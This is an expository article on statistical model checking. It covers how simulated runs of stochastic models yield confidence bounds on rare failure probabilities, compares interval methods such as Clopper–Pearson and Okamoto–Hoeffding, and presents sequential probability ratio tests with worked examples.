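# Statistical model checking: confidence bounds on rare failures from simulated runs of stochastic models

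## Stochastic models, simulated runs and confidence bounds

Statistical model checking uses simulation to estimate how likely a system is to fail. An analyst writes a stochastic model of the system, meaning one whose behaviour depends partly on chance, and defines precisely what counts as a failure. A computer runs the model many times, checks each run against that definition, and uses the number of failures to calculate an estimate of the failure probability, or an upper bound on it, with a stated confidence. Researchers have applied the method to hardware, biology and computer security. It works on models far too large to analyse exhaustively, but the failures people most want to rule out rarely occur in simulations.

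### Markov chains, runs and properties

The simplest model in wide use is the discrete-time Markov chain. It has a set of states, an initial state and, for each state, a probability distribution over the states that may come next. Time advances in steps, and the next state depends only on the present one. Take a pump that starts out working, can become worn, and can break once it is worn:

| Present state | Next: working | Next: worn | Next: broken |
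|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Worn | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A run, also called a trace or path, is one simulated execution, which here is a sequence of states. Its probability is the product of the transition probabilities along it, so the run (working, worn, worn, broken) has probability 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.003.

A property is a precise statement that is true or false of a run. "The pump breaks within three steps" is a time-bounded property. The pump can break at the second step (probability 0.01), or at the third after an extra step spent working (0.009) or worn (0.003), so the property has a total probability of 0.022. Analysts usually write properties in temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events. Its central operator is the bounded "until". The property *A until B within t* is true of a run if B happens no later than time t and A holds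 at every moment before B happens. The simulator stops a run as soon as B happens, A fails or time runs out, then records a 1 if the run is a failure and a 0 otherwise.

The statistical analysis uses only that single digit from each run. If n is the number of runs and p is the true failure probability, the n results behave like n tosses of a coin that lands heads with unknown probability p. This is true whether the model has three states or too many for any computer to list.

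The same procedure also applies to richer models. A continuous-time Markov chain adds a random waiting time in each state. A Markov decision process adds choices made by a controller or an adversary, so p has a definite value only once someone fixes a rule for making those choices. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) defines a probabilistic program as an ordinary program with two additional statements, one that draws a random value and one that conditions on an observation.

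### Why simulate at all

Small models don't need simulation, because probabilistic model checking can compute p numerically from the whole state space, typically by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. If one pump has 3 states, ten pumps have 59,049 and forty have about 10^19. The description of forty pumps is barely longer than the description of one, and a simulator works from that description, keeping only the current run in memory.

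The field dates from 2002, when Younes and Simmons, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, proposed a procedure that needs only sample runs from a model. It therefore covered systems with arbitrary waiting-time distributions, for which no symbolic method existed. The procedure tests whether the probability of a property is at least some threshold, and the user can cap the probability of each kind of wrong answer. In *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004) estimated the probability itself, using a number of runs known in advance.

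Hérault and colleagues also compared their simulation method with PRISM, a leading exhaustive tool, on the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which neighbours around a table share forks and each needs two to eat. With 3 philosophers the model had 770 states, and PRISM finished in 0.4 seconds while the simulation took 35. PRISM was still faster with 20 philosophers. With 25 the model had about 10^24 states, which PRISM could handle only because it stores them in compressed symbolic form, and PRISM took 2,470 seconds while the simulation took 531. With 30 philosophers PRISM ran out of memory on a machine with 512 megabytes, whereas the simulation handled 100 philosophers in 8,364 seconds. Computers now have more memory, which raises this kind of limit but does not remove it. PRISM now has its own simulator, which PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking* recommends for very large models when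 normal model checking is infeasible.

Simulation gives up certainty and, more seriously, precision. The analyst chooses ε, the largest acceptable error in the estimate, and δ, the allowed probability of exceeding it. Hérault and colleagues set δ to one in ten billion, which requires relatively few extra runs, and ε to 0.01, because the number of runs grows quickly as ε shrinks. An error of 0.01 is acceptable when checking whether a protocol nearly always works, but it is too large to distinguish a failure probability of one in a thousand from one in a billion.

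### The example walk

Judging a statistical method requires a model whose true p is known. One such model is a random walk on the whole numbers from 0 to 20. It starts at 1, and at each step moves up with probability 1/3 and down with probability 2/3. A run ends in failure if the walk reaches 20 before 0, and ends safely if it reaches 0 first. There is no time limit, but every run ends with probability 1.

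Let h(i) be the probability of failure from position i, so that h(0) = 0 and h(20) = 1. Conditioning on the next step gives, for every position in between,

h(i) = (1/3) h(i+1) + (2/3) h(i−1).

Multiplying by 3 and rearranging,

h(i+1) − h(i) = 2 [h(i) − h(i−1)].

Each increment is twice the one before. The first is h(1) − h(0) = h(1), so the twenty increments between 0 and 20 are h(1), 2h(1), 4h(1) and so on up to 2^19 h(1). They add up to (2^20 − 1) h(1), and they must also add up to h(20) − h(0) = 1. Hence

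p = h(1) = 1/(2^20 − 1) = 1/1,048,575, or about 9.5 × 10^-7.

Two-thirds of runs end after one step, and the average run lasts about three steps. Simulating the walk therefore takes very little compute, but 100,000 runs have only a 9% chance of containing a failure.

### Confidence, coverage and soundness

A confidence procedure is a rule that turns the n results into an interval for p. Its confidence level, 1 − δ, is the minimum share of intervals that should contain p over many repetitions of the n runs. Its coverage is the share that do contain p, which can be far from the confidence level. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, call a procedure "sound" only if its coverage is at least the confidence level for every possible p. Many common procedures reach the stated level only on average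 over all values of p between 0 and 1.

For rare failures, an interval's coverage can be far below its stated confidence. The textbook 95% interval, called the Wald interval, is the observed failure rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. With 100,000 runs of the example walk, no run fails in 91% of repetitions. The observed rate and estimated standard error are then both zero, so the interval is the single point 0, which does not contain p. Its coverage is therefore about 9%, not the stated 95%. Averaging coverage over all p hides this defect, because probabilities this small make up a tiny part of the range from 0 to 1. Budde and colleagues found that many existing tools use unsound procedures, or sound ones that need more runs than necessary.

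A confidence level is a property of the procedure before the data arrive, so even a valid 95% interval does not have a 95% probability of containing p once it has been computed. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a deliberately silly procedure for estimating a mean. The procedure draws two values and reports the interval of all real numbers if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. This is a valid 50% procedure, but nobody who saw either result would give it a 50% chance of containing the mean.

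It is easy to reverse the condition in a statistical guarantee. Younes and Simmons correctly require that the probability of rejecting a hypothesis, given that it is true, be small, but a few lines later they state the guarantee as the probability that the hypothesis is true, given that the test rejected it. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings of statistical results in every group, including people with substantial statistical training.

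Suppose a regulator examines 1,000 controllers and approves each one whose 95% upper bound on the failure probability p falls below a target u. If p exceeds u for all 1,000, a sound procedure will wrongly approve at most 50 on average. To estimate the probability that an approved controller meets the target, the regulator would also need a rough idea of what fraction of all controllers meet it.

### Chance inside the model, ignorance about it

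All of this concerns chance inside the model, such as which way the walk steps or whether the worn pump breaks. Enough runs can make the resulting error as small as desired, but they don't reduce uncertainty about the model itself. If the true chance of an upward step in the example walk were 0.4 instead of 1/3, the same derivation, with increments growing by a factor of 1.5, would give a failure probability of about 1.5 × 10^-4, which is 158 times larger. A modest data set could easily miss that difference in the step probability, and a billion runs of the original model would then give a narrow interval around the wrong failure probability.

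Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) write in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that coverage is a property of a long series of intervals computed from valid models. Engineers can sometimes check a model's validity by measuring components. Validity is much harder to check when the model describes, for example, how an AI system affects the world around it.

### Independent runs from the intended distribution

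The coin-tossing picture also requires each run to follow the model's own probabilities and to be independent of the others. Hérault and colleagues' guarantee, for instance, comes from an inequality about sums of independent 0-or-1 variables. If a faulty script restarts the random number generator from the same seed for each run, all 10,000 runs are copies of one run, and an interval computed as though they were independent is far too narrow. Runs from a deliberately altered model estimate the altered model's failure probability, unless the analyst uses weights to correct for the alteration.

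Conditioning on data makes the requirement take more computation to meet. Suppose a probabilistic program tosses two fair coins and then contains the observation that at least one came up heads. The intended distribution is now over only the executions that agree with the observation. Rejection sampling draws from it by running the program repeatedly and discarding every execution that contradicts the observation. The remaining executions are independent and have exactly the right distribution. *A Domain-Theoretic Approach to Statistical Programming Languages* (2021) gives the average number of attempts per usable run as one over the probability of the observation. That is 4/3 for the two coins and about a million for a record of twenty fair tosses that must match exactly. *How long, O Bayesian network, will I sample thee?* (2018) reports networks for which the expected sampling time exceeded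 10^18. If failure is also rare, many usable runs are needed, and each requires this average number of attempts.

The usual way to avoid that computation is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes each new sample by modifying the last one. It often needs far less computation, but consecutive samples resemble each other, and in general their distribution only approaches the intended one as the chain grows long. A bound derived for independent runs therefore does not hold for these samples. Error bounds for dependent samples exist, but they require a guarantee of how quickly the effect of the chain's starting point fades, which is hard to obtain for a realistic program.

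When a program draws its random values directly and does not condition on observations, independent runs are easy to get, and programmers can put statistical checks in the code. Sampson, Panchekha and colleagues (2014) introduced probabilistic assertions for this purpose in *Expressing and Verifying Probabilistic Assertions*. A probabilistic assertion must hold with at least a given probability, at a given confidence, rather than on every execution as an ordinary assertion must. Their first example adds random noise to a user's location for privacy and asserts that the result is within 10 miles of the true location at least 90% of the time. Their tool, Mayhap, extracts the random part of a C or C++ program, simplifies it algebraically, samples what remains, and returns true, false or unverifiable. On their test programs, it was on average 24 times faster than running the original program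 repeatedly.

Some of that speed comes from replacing large sums of random values with a normal distribution, an approximation that tends to be least accurate in the tails, where rare failures lie. The sampling is also coarse, with 8,321 samples giving an accuracy of three percentage points at 95% confidence. This is adequate for a 90% requirement on location noise, but 8,321 samples of the example walk would have a more than 99% chance of containing no failures.

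## How many runs a bound on a probability needs

The number of runs depends on what the analyst wants to know about p. Estimating any probability to within one percentage point takes about 10,000 runs at 95% confidence. Showing that p is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs, if none of them fails. Measuring a probability of one in a million with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 million runs.

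### The Okamoto–Hoeffding bound

Suppose k of n independent runs fail, so that the observed failure rate is k/n. The Chernoff argument limits how often this rate overshoots p by ε or more. For any positive number t, the rate reaches p + ε exactly when e^(tk) reaches e^(tn(p+ε)). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. Therefore

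P(k/n ≥ p + ε) ≤ E[e^(tk)] / e^(tn(p+ε)).

Because the runs are independent, the mean of e^(tk) is a product of n equal factors, one per run, and each factor is 1 − p + pe^t. The inequality holds for every positive t, so it holds for the t that makes the right-hand side smallest. Writing q for p + ε, that choice gives

P(k/n ≥ q) ≤ e^(−nD), where D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This still contains the unknown p. To remove it, treat D as a function of ε. Both D and its slope are 0 at ε = 0, and its second derivative is 1/(q(1 − q)). Since q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, the second derivative is at least 4, and integrating twice gives D ≥ 2ε². Hence

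P(k/n ≥ p + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

Budde and colleagues trace this inequality to a 1959 paper by Okamoto. It often carries Hoeffding's name instead, because Hoeffding proved a more general version for sums of any independent bounded quantities. The same argument covers rates that fall short of p. Allowing each direction half of the error probability δ gives the number of runs that keeps the estimate within ε of p with probability at least 1 − δ:

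n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

At 95% confidence and ε = 0.01, ln 40 is 3.689, and dividing by 0.0002 gives 18,445 runs. An analyst can work out n before the first run because the formula doesn't depend on p or on the size of the model. It doesn't depend on p because the proof replaces q(1 − q) with its largest possible value, 1/4. This makes little difference when p is near one half, but when p is near one in a million, the second derivative starts near a million and the proof treats it as 4.

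### Inverting the binomial distribution

Clopper and Pearson's interval, published in 1934, avoids this loss by using the exact distribution of k. If the failure probability is p, the chance of seeing k or fewer failures in n runs is

the sum, for j from 0 to k, of C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j runs fail. For a fixed k, this chance falls as p rises. The upper limit of the interval is the p at which it has fallen to δ/2. Any larger p would make so few failures less likely than δ/2. The lower limit is the p at which the chance of k *or more* failures equals δ/2. If no run fails the lower limit is 0, and if every run fails the upper limit is 1.

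For every p and every n, the interval contains the true p with at least the stated confidence. It falls entirely below p only when k is so small that the total probability of counts that low is under δ/2, and entirely above p only when k is so large that the total probability of counts that high is under δ/2. Because failures come in whole numbers, these two probabilities are rarely close to δ/2, so the coverage is somewhat higher than the stated confidence. Software computes the limits from quantiles of the beta distribution in a fraction of a second.

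A Clopper–Pearson interval is never wider than the Okamoto–Hoeffding interval for the same data. By the Chernoff argument, if p equalled the Okamoto–Hoeffding upper limit, the chance of k or fewer failures would be at most δ/2. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the value of p at which that chance equals δ/2, so it can't be higher than the Okamoto–Hoeffding limit. The same reasoning applies to the lower limits.

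At 95% confidence and ε = 0.01, Budde and colleagues give a worst case of 9,701 runs for Clopper–Pearson, against 18,445 for the Hoeffding bound. The worst case is an observed rate of one half, and the interval is narrower at other rates. With no failures, 183 runs are enough for an interval 0.02 wide. The textbook normal interval, which is not sound, needs 9,604 runs in its worst case, about 1% fewer than Clopper–Pearson.

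Nimal (2010) added several of these methods to PRISM for the dissertation *Statistical Approaches for Probabilistic Model Checking* and found a similar gap in practice. On a model of a polling system, the Okamoto–Hoeffding method took about 18,450 runs. At the same settings, a normal-type interval took fewer than 9,200 and missed the true value about as often as its stated confidence allows. The model's probability was evidently not close to 0 or 1, where normal-type intervals are unreliable.

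Even so, Okamoto–Hoeffding remained the standard choice in part of the field for years. In *What Are the Odds?* (2024), Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft surveyed algorithms that estimate each unknown transition probability of a Markov decision process from samples, and found that nearly all used it. One team had developed a new method, which turned out to be a weaker version of Clopper–Pearson. Combining better intervals with better use of the model's known structure cut the number of samples needed by up to two orders of magnitude.

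### Why the normal interval fails near zero

The Wald interval has 9% coverage on the example walk because a count with a small mean does not follow a bell curve, and because the same count determines both the interval's centre and its width. An unluckily low count makes both the estimate and the error margin too small, and a count of zero makes the margin zero.

The defect persists when a few failures do occur. With p = 10^-6 and 5 million runs, five failures are expected. If only two occur, the upper limit corresponds to 2 + 1.96√2 = 4.8 failures, which is less than 5. Counts of 0, 1 and 2 therefore put the whole interval below p, and they occur in 12.5% of repetitions. Counts of 12 or more put the whole interval above p but occur in only 0.5% of repetitions, so nearly all the errors understate p.

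Bai and Lam (2023) tested this case among others in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*. Their motivation was the safety evaluation of autonomous vehicles and other intelligent systems, which are often too complicated for specialised rare-event methods. They set p to 10^-6, repeated each simulated experiment 100,000 times, and recorded how often each 95% interval contained p:

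| Expected failures, np | Runs | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 million | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 10 million | 92.6% | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| 30 | 30 million | 93.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| 50 | 50 million | 95.1% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| 100 | 100 million | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.5% |

Wilson's interval also relies on a normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate p rather than from the data. It therefore has a positive width even when k = 0, with an upper limit of about 3.8/n. Its coverage stays close to 95% throughout the table, but the table starts at five expected failures. In 100,000 runs of the example walk, we expect only about 0.1 failures. A single failure then puts Wilson's lower limit at 1.8 × 10^-6, above the true probability of 9.5 × 10^-7, so the interval misses the true value in the 9% of repetitions that contain a failure.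 The Clopper–Pearson interval misses it only when two or more runs fail, which happens in 0.4% of repetitions.

A common rule of thumb is to trust the normal (Wald) interval once enough failures have occurred, say 30. Bai and Lam point out that this reasoning is circular, because inferring from 30 observed failures that the expected number, np, is about 30 already assumes that the count is close to its mean. The analyst can avoid the circularity by deciding beforehand to keep running until the 30th failure, because the random quantity is then the number of runs, whose distribution is known. In their experiments with this design, the Wald interval's coverage was close to 95% even with a target of five failures, though no proof guarantees this.

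Bai and Lam also derived two new sound intervals with simple formulas. Both are too wide for practical use, but one of them implies that the Wald upper limit differs from a valid one by at most a constant divided by n. This difference is relatively small when many runs fail, but it makes up the entire bound when none do, because the Wald upper limit is then zero. They recommend Clopper–Pearson when the stated confidence must hold, and Wilson otherwise.

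### What the tools do

Many users rely on their software's default interval. Budde and colleagues checked the defaults of 11 statistical model checkers for estimating probabilities. Eight accepted a fixed number of runs, and five of those used a sound method. COSMOS and UPPAAL SMC used Clopper–Pearson, while C-SMC, Plasma Lab and the then-current version of MODES used Okamoto–Hoeffding. The other three, FIG, PRISM and SBIP, used intervals based on a normal approximation.

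The results were worse when the user set the precision ε and the tool chose the number of runs. Of the ten tools that offer this, only Plasma Lab and SBIP do it soundly, both with Okamoto–Hoeffding. Two others use a method that appears sound in experiments but lacks a full proof. The remaining six recompute an interval after each run and stop once it is narrow enough. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) compares this to repeating an experiment until the result looks right. Stopping this way can make even Clopper–Pearson unsound.

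Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper–Pearson in both settings. Given ε, the tool should calculate the smallest n at which even the widest interval is no wider than 2ε, and then do that many runs. If p is probably far from one half, a two-step version can need fewer runs. It uses part of δ to get a rough interval for p, then calculates n from the worst case within that interval. Budde and colleagues advise against ever using Okamoto–Hoeffding for probabilities. Two other sound methods give shorter intervals than Clopper–Pearson, but they are intricate to implement and take a great deal of computation.

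### Bounds from runs without a failure

For a catastrophe that must be rarer than one in a million, the analyst mainly needs an upper bound, and usually hopes to see no failures at all. If p were u or more, the chance of n runs without a failure would be at most (1 − u)^n, which is at most e^(−un). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / u.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so about 3/u failure-free runs show that p is below u. This result, called the rule of three, is the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for k = 0, with all of δ assigned to the upper side. *Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* (2026) applies the rule to simplified physical models with randomly drawn coefficients. If about 3,000 draws all pass a stability check, then at 95% confidence at least 99.9% of possible draws would pass.

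The table gives the number of failure-free runs needed for smaller targets and the time they take at one run per second. The last column gives the number of runs required by the one-sided Okamoto–Hoeffding bound, n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2ε²), with ε = u.

| Target u | Runs at 95% confidence | Time at one run per second | Runs at δ = 10^-9 | Okamoto–Hoeffding runs at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 2,996 | 50 minutes | 20,724 | 1.5 million |
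| 10^-4 | 29,958 | 8.3 hours | 207,233 | 1.5 × 10^8 |
| 10^-5 | 299,574 | 3.5 days | 2.1 million | 1.5 × 10^10 |
| 10^-6 | 3.0 million | 35 days | 20.7 million | 1.5 × 10^12 |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 347 days | 207 million | 1.5 × 10^14 |
| 10^-8 | 300 million | 9.5 years | 2.1 billion | 1.5 × 10^16 |
| 10^-9 | 3.0 billion | 95 years | 20.7 billion | 1.5 × 10^18 |

For u = 10^-6, Okamoto–Hoeffding needs 500,000 times as many runs. The number it needs grows with the square of 1/u, because it allows for a variance as large as a fair coin's when the actual variance is close to p. From the same 3 million failure-free runs, it gives an upper bound of 7 × 10^-4. A tool that defaults to it can therefore report an upper bound hundreds of times higher than the data support.

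Reducing δ takes far fewer additional runs than reducing the bound u by the same factor. Moving δ from 0.05 to one in a billion multiplies the number of runs by 6.9, whatever the target u. Making δ ten times smaller takes another 2.3/u failure-free runs, whereas making u ten times smaller multiplies the total number of runs by ten. A report of "99.9999999% confidence" may therefore reflect only a modest amount of simulation. For example, 20 failure-free runs give a 95% upper bound of 14%, and 139 give the same bound at δ = 10^-9.

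Small samples are enough when the probabilities are moderate. In *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking*, Li, Crowley and colleagues (2025) used the Clopper–Pearson method to study attacks that infer secrets from a processor's behaviour, such as its timing. Most of their experiments needed about 20 runs for 90–95% confidence, because the thresholds were not extreme. They suggest adding runs until the calculated confidence reaches the target, but the method's guarantee assumes that the number of runs is fixed in advance.

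A system that satisfies p < u can still fail the failure-free test, and it has a high chance of passing only if p is well below u. The chance of no failures in 3/u runs is 22% if p is half of u, 74% if p is a tenth of u, and 97% if p is a hundredth of u. The example walk's p is just below 10^-6, so 3.0 million runs of it have a 6% chance of containing no failures. For the weaker target of 10^-5, which takes about 300,000 runs, the chance is 75%.

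A plan that allows some failures is less likely to reject a good system, but it needs more runs. At 95% confidence, allowing one failure raises the number of runs from 3.0/u to 4.7/u, allowing two raises it to 6.3/u, and allowing ten raises it to 17/u. The analyst has to choose the number of allowed failures before starting. If the analyst plans for zero failures but extends the test to 4.7/u runs after seeing one, a system with p = u gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

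### The cost of measuring a rare probability

An upper bound can be far above p, which is enough for approving a system but often not for comparing two designs or combining risks. Those tasks need an estimate with a small relative error. The standard error of k/n is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error r, and solving for n gives

n = (1 − p) / (r²p), or about 1/(r²p) when p is small.

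For the example walk and r = 0.1, this is 100 × 1,048,574, or about 1.05 × 10^8 runs. A 95% interval extending 10% either side of p would need almost four times as many. The walk's runs are so short that an ordinary computer can finish 10^8 of them in minutes, but the same number of runs would take more than three years with a model that takes one second per run.

Rubino and Tuffin (2009) give the same calculation in their tutorial *An Introduction to Monte Carlo Methods and Rare Event Simulation*, and put the probabilities of many rare events of practical interest between 10^-10 and 10^-8. At 10^-9, crude simulation needs a billion runs on average to produce one failure, and 10^11 runs to reduce the relative standard error to 10%. If n is much smaller than 1/p and a failure still occurs, the estimate is far too high. One failure in 100,000 runs of the example walk gives an estimate of 10^-5,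 more than ten times the true value.

The formula for n contains p, which the analyst is trying to estimate. The relative standard error is about 1/√k, where k is the number of failures observed, so an error of 10% takes about 100 failures however rare they are. The analyst can plan to run until the hundredth failure without knowing p, but can't predict how long that will take. The only ways to reduce the total computation are to make each run take less of it or to make failures more frequent in a way that the analysis can correct for, as importance sampling and splitting do.

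### Testing for one in a billion

Two 1993 papers argued that testing could not demonstrate the reliability that regulators and engineers required of safety-critical software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considered a system with a failure probability of 10^-9 per ten-hour mission. One copy of the system would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure, and with 10,000 copies running at once the average wait would still be 114 years. By the rule of three, those 10,000 copies would have to run for about 340 years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is no higher than 10^-9 per mission.

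Butler and Finelli also examined the popular shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 between the first bug fix and the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the target. At ten inputs per second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years on average.

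Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. If a system receives one input per day in service and a tester can feed it one every tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. They set such systems aside because flight controls process ten or more inputs per second and testers can seldom run them much faster than real time. A stochastic model can fall within the exception. If a computer simulates a ten-hour mission in one second, 3 billion missions take 95 years on one processor but three and a half days on 10,000.

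Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. On their assumptions, an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure should give even odds that the system will run for another t hours without one. To give even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must therefore first see a billion failure-free hours. The same assumptions give a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 3/t per hour, which matches the rule of three. This is a legitimate statement about the rate itself because the calculation includes a prior.

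An observer with strong prior beliefs needs less testing, but those beliefs need evidence too. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded on every previous project. After n successes in n projects, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, far too low to support a claim about one failure in a billion hours. They did not think the requirement itself was excessive, because at 10^-9 failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

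Revisiting the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that faster computers now let engineers run very long tests on emulators, programs that imitate the target hardware. They also said that some readers had wrongly credited them with a fixed limit of 10^-4 or 10^-5 failures per demand. They had argued that each kind of evidence has limits, which vary with the system and shift as technology improves. Meanwhile, requirements had become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station needed a failure probability of at most 10^-7 per demand, and the one for a proposed British reactor needed 10^-9. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard recognises how hard it is to demonstrate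 ultra-high reliability this way.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, once long tests are feasible, more of the doubt is about the test itself. The software that supplies the inputs may omit a dangerous situation, and the program that judges the outputs may record a failure as a success. If that program misses half of all failures at random, the true upper bound is twice the calculated one. If it misses every failure of a certain kind, no number of runs will give any information about that kind.

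Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that engineers can rarely be certain a reliability claim is true, so they should treat their doubts formally. Suppose an engineer assigns probability x to the test being worthless, and otherwise accepts that the failure probability p is at most y. In the worst case, a worthless test conceals a system that always fails. Without further evidence, the engineer can therefore only conclude that the chance of failure on the next mission is at most x + (1 − x)y. If y is 10^-9 and x is one in a thousand, this bound is about one in a thousand. More runs can reduce y, but x stays the same until someone checks the test.

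## Testing a probability against a threshold run by run

An analyst who only has to approve or reject a system does not have to fix the number of runs in advance. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test, which evaluates the evidence after each observation and stops once the evidence is strong enough to decide either way. In 2002, Younes and Simmons applied the test to model checking, with each simulated run as an observation. It often needs about half as many runs as a fixed-size test with the same error rates, but the analyst must choose a range of p in which either verdict is acceptable.

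### The algorithm and its limits

The analyst chooses two failure probabilities, p0 and a larger p1. A system with p ≤ p0 should pass and a system with p ≥ p1 should not. The permitted chance of rejecting the former is α, and the permitted chance of approving the latter is β. After n runs with k failures, the likelihood ratio compares how probable these results are under the two values:

L = [p1^k (1 − p1)^(n−k)] / [p0^k (1 − p0)^(n−k)].

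It is easiest to track the logarithm of L as a running score:

1. Start the score at 0.
2. Simulate one run. If it fails, add ln(p1/p0). If not, subtract ln((1 − p0)/(1 − p1)).
3. Reject the system if the score has reached ln A, and approve it if the score has fallen to ln B. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Wald's limits are A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α). Every sequence of results that ends in rejection is at least A times as probable under p1 as under p0, because the test rejects only when this ratio reaches A. The total probability of rejection is therefore also at least A times as large under p1. If α′ and β′ are the actual error rates, this means 1 − β′ ≥ Aα′. The sequences that end in approval similarly give β′ ≤ B(1 − α′). Wald treated both inequalities as equalities, substituted the permitted error rates α and β, and solved for A and B.

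The result is approximate because the score usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it. The inequalities still guarantee that the actual rates satisfy α′ ≤ α/(1 − β), β′ ≤ β/(1 − α), and α′ + β′ ≤ α + β. With both permitted rates at 5%, neither actual rate can exceed 5.3%. *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2014) presents the limits as guaranteeing α and β themselves, which is slightly too strong. Setting A = 1/α and B = β does guarantee them, but takes a few more runs.

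### A worked example

With p0 = 0.0005, p1 = 0.001 and 5% for both error rates, the limits on the score are plus and minus ln 19, or 2.944. A failure adds ln 2, or 0.693, and any other run subtracts 0.0005004. The score reaches the lower limit after 5,885 runs without a failure, and each failure along the way adds about 1,386 runs. Four failures add only 2.77, so they can never lead to rejection.

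| Failures so far | Reject if the latest came by run | Approve if no more come by run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5,885 |
| 1 | – | 7,271 |
| 2 | – | 8,657 |
| 5 | 1,046 | 12,816 |
| 8 | 5,205 | 16,975 |

The failure-free test for 0.001 takes only about 3,000 runs, but a system with p = 0.0005 has only a 22% chance of passing it, compared with about 96% for this test.

The actual error rates here are about 4.0% for wrongly rejecting a system at p0 and 5.05% for wrongly approving one at p1. A failure can push the score well past the upper limit, but each run without a failure lowers it so little that it stops almost exactly at the lower limit. Wrongful approval, the dangerous error, therefore slightly exceeds its permitted rate. Setting B = β corrects this and raises the number of failure-free runs needed for approval from 5,885 to 5,987.

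### How long the test takes

The average final score equals the average number of runs multiplied by the average change per run. If R is the probability of rejection at the true p, and we ignore the overshoot, the average number of runs is about

[R ln A + (1 − R) ln B] / [p ln(p1/p0) − (1 − p) ln((1 − p0)/(1 − p1))].

In the example, this gives an average of 17,300 runs at p = 0.0005 and 13,700 at p = 0.001. Near p = 0.00072, upward and downward changes cancel on average and the formula becomes 0/0. A similar argument using the squared changes gives about 25,000 runs there, close to the peak. The true averages are 2% to 9% higher because of overshoot. The test is faster away from the peak. A system with p = 0.01 usually fails after about 500 runs, and the example walk has a 99.4% chance of passing at the first opportunity, after 5,885 runs.

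A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 31,400 runs and approves the system if at most 22 fail. The sequential test needs fewer runs on average for every p, although a single test can take more than 31,400. No test with the same error rates has a lower average when p equals p0 or p1. Thresholds a thousand times smaller multiply all these run counts by a thousand, so approval at one in a million takes at least 5.9 million runs.

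### The indifference region

The range between p0 and p1 is the indifference region. If p lies inside it, the test still ends with probability 1, but neither error rate applies. At p = 0.00072 the two verdicts are about equally likely, and the output does not indicate this. Budde and colleagues consider the test sound only if the user accepts the region as the tolerated error, the role that ε plays for an interval.

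Tools commonly centre the region on the target u, so a system with p slightly above u can pass about half the time. For a catastrophic failure it is safer to set p1 = u, so that every system at or above the target has at most about a 5% chance of approval. The test then also rejects some systems that meet the target. The example walk's p is just under one in a million, but a test with p1 = 10^-6 and p0 = 5 × 10^-7 would reject it about 92% of the time.

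The region must also be narrow enough to stay between 0 and 1. Kim, Kim and Kim, in *Statistical Model Checking for Safety Critical Hybrid Systems*, tested whether a car's fuel controller would run for 100 seconds without cutting off the fuel for a full second. In one set of experiments, the region extended 0.03 either side of each threshold, so for the threshold of 0.99 its upper end was 1.02, which is not a probability. With error rates of 10%, the sequential test accepted that the controller met this threshold, after an average of 5.6 runs, even though it had rejected the weaker threshold of 0.9. This is probably because, in the published formula, the first bad run introduces the factor 1 − 1.02, which makes the ratio negative and therefore below the limit for acceptance. A region extending 0.01 either side of a failure probability of one in a million would also be invalid, because its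 lower end would be below zero.

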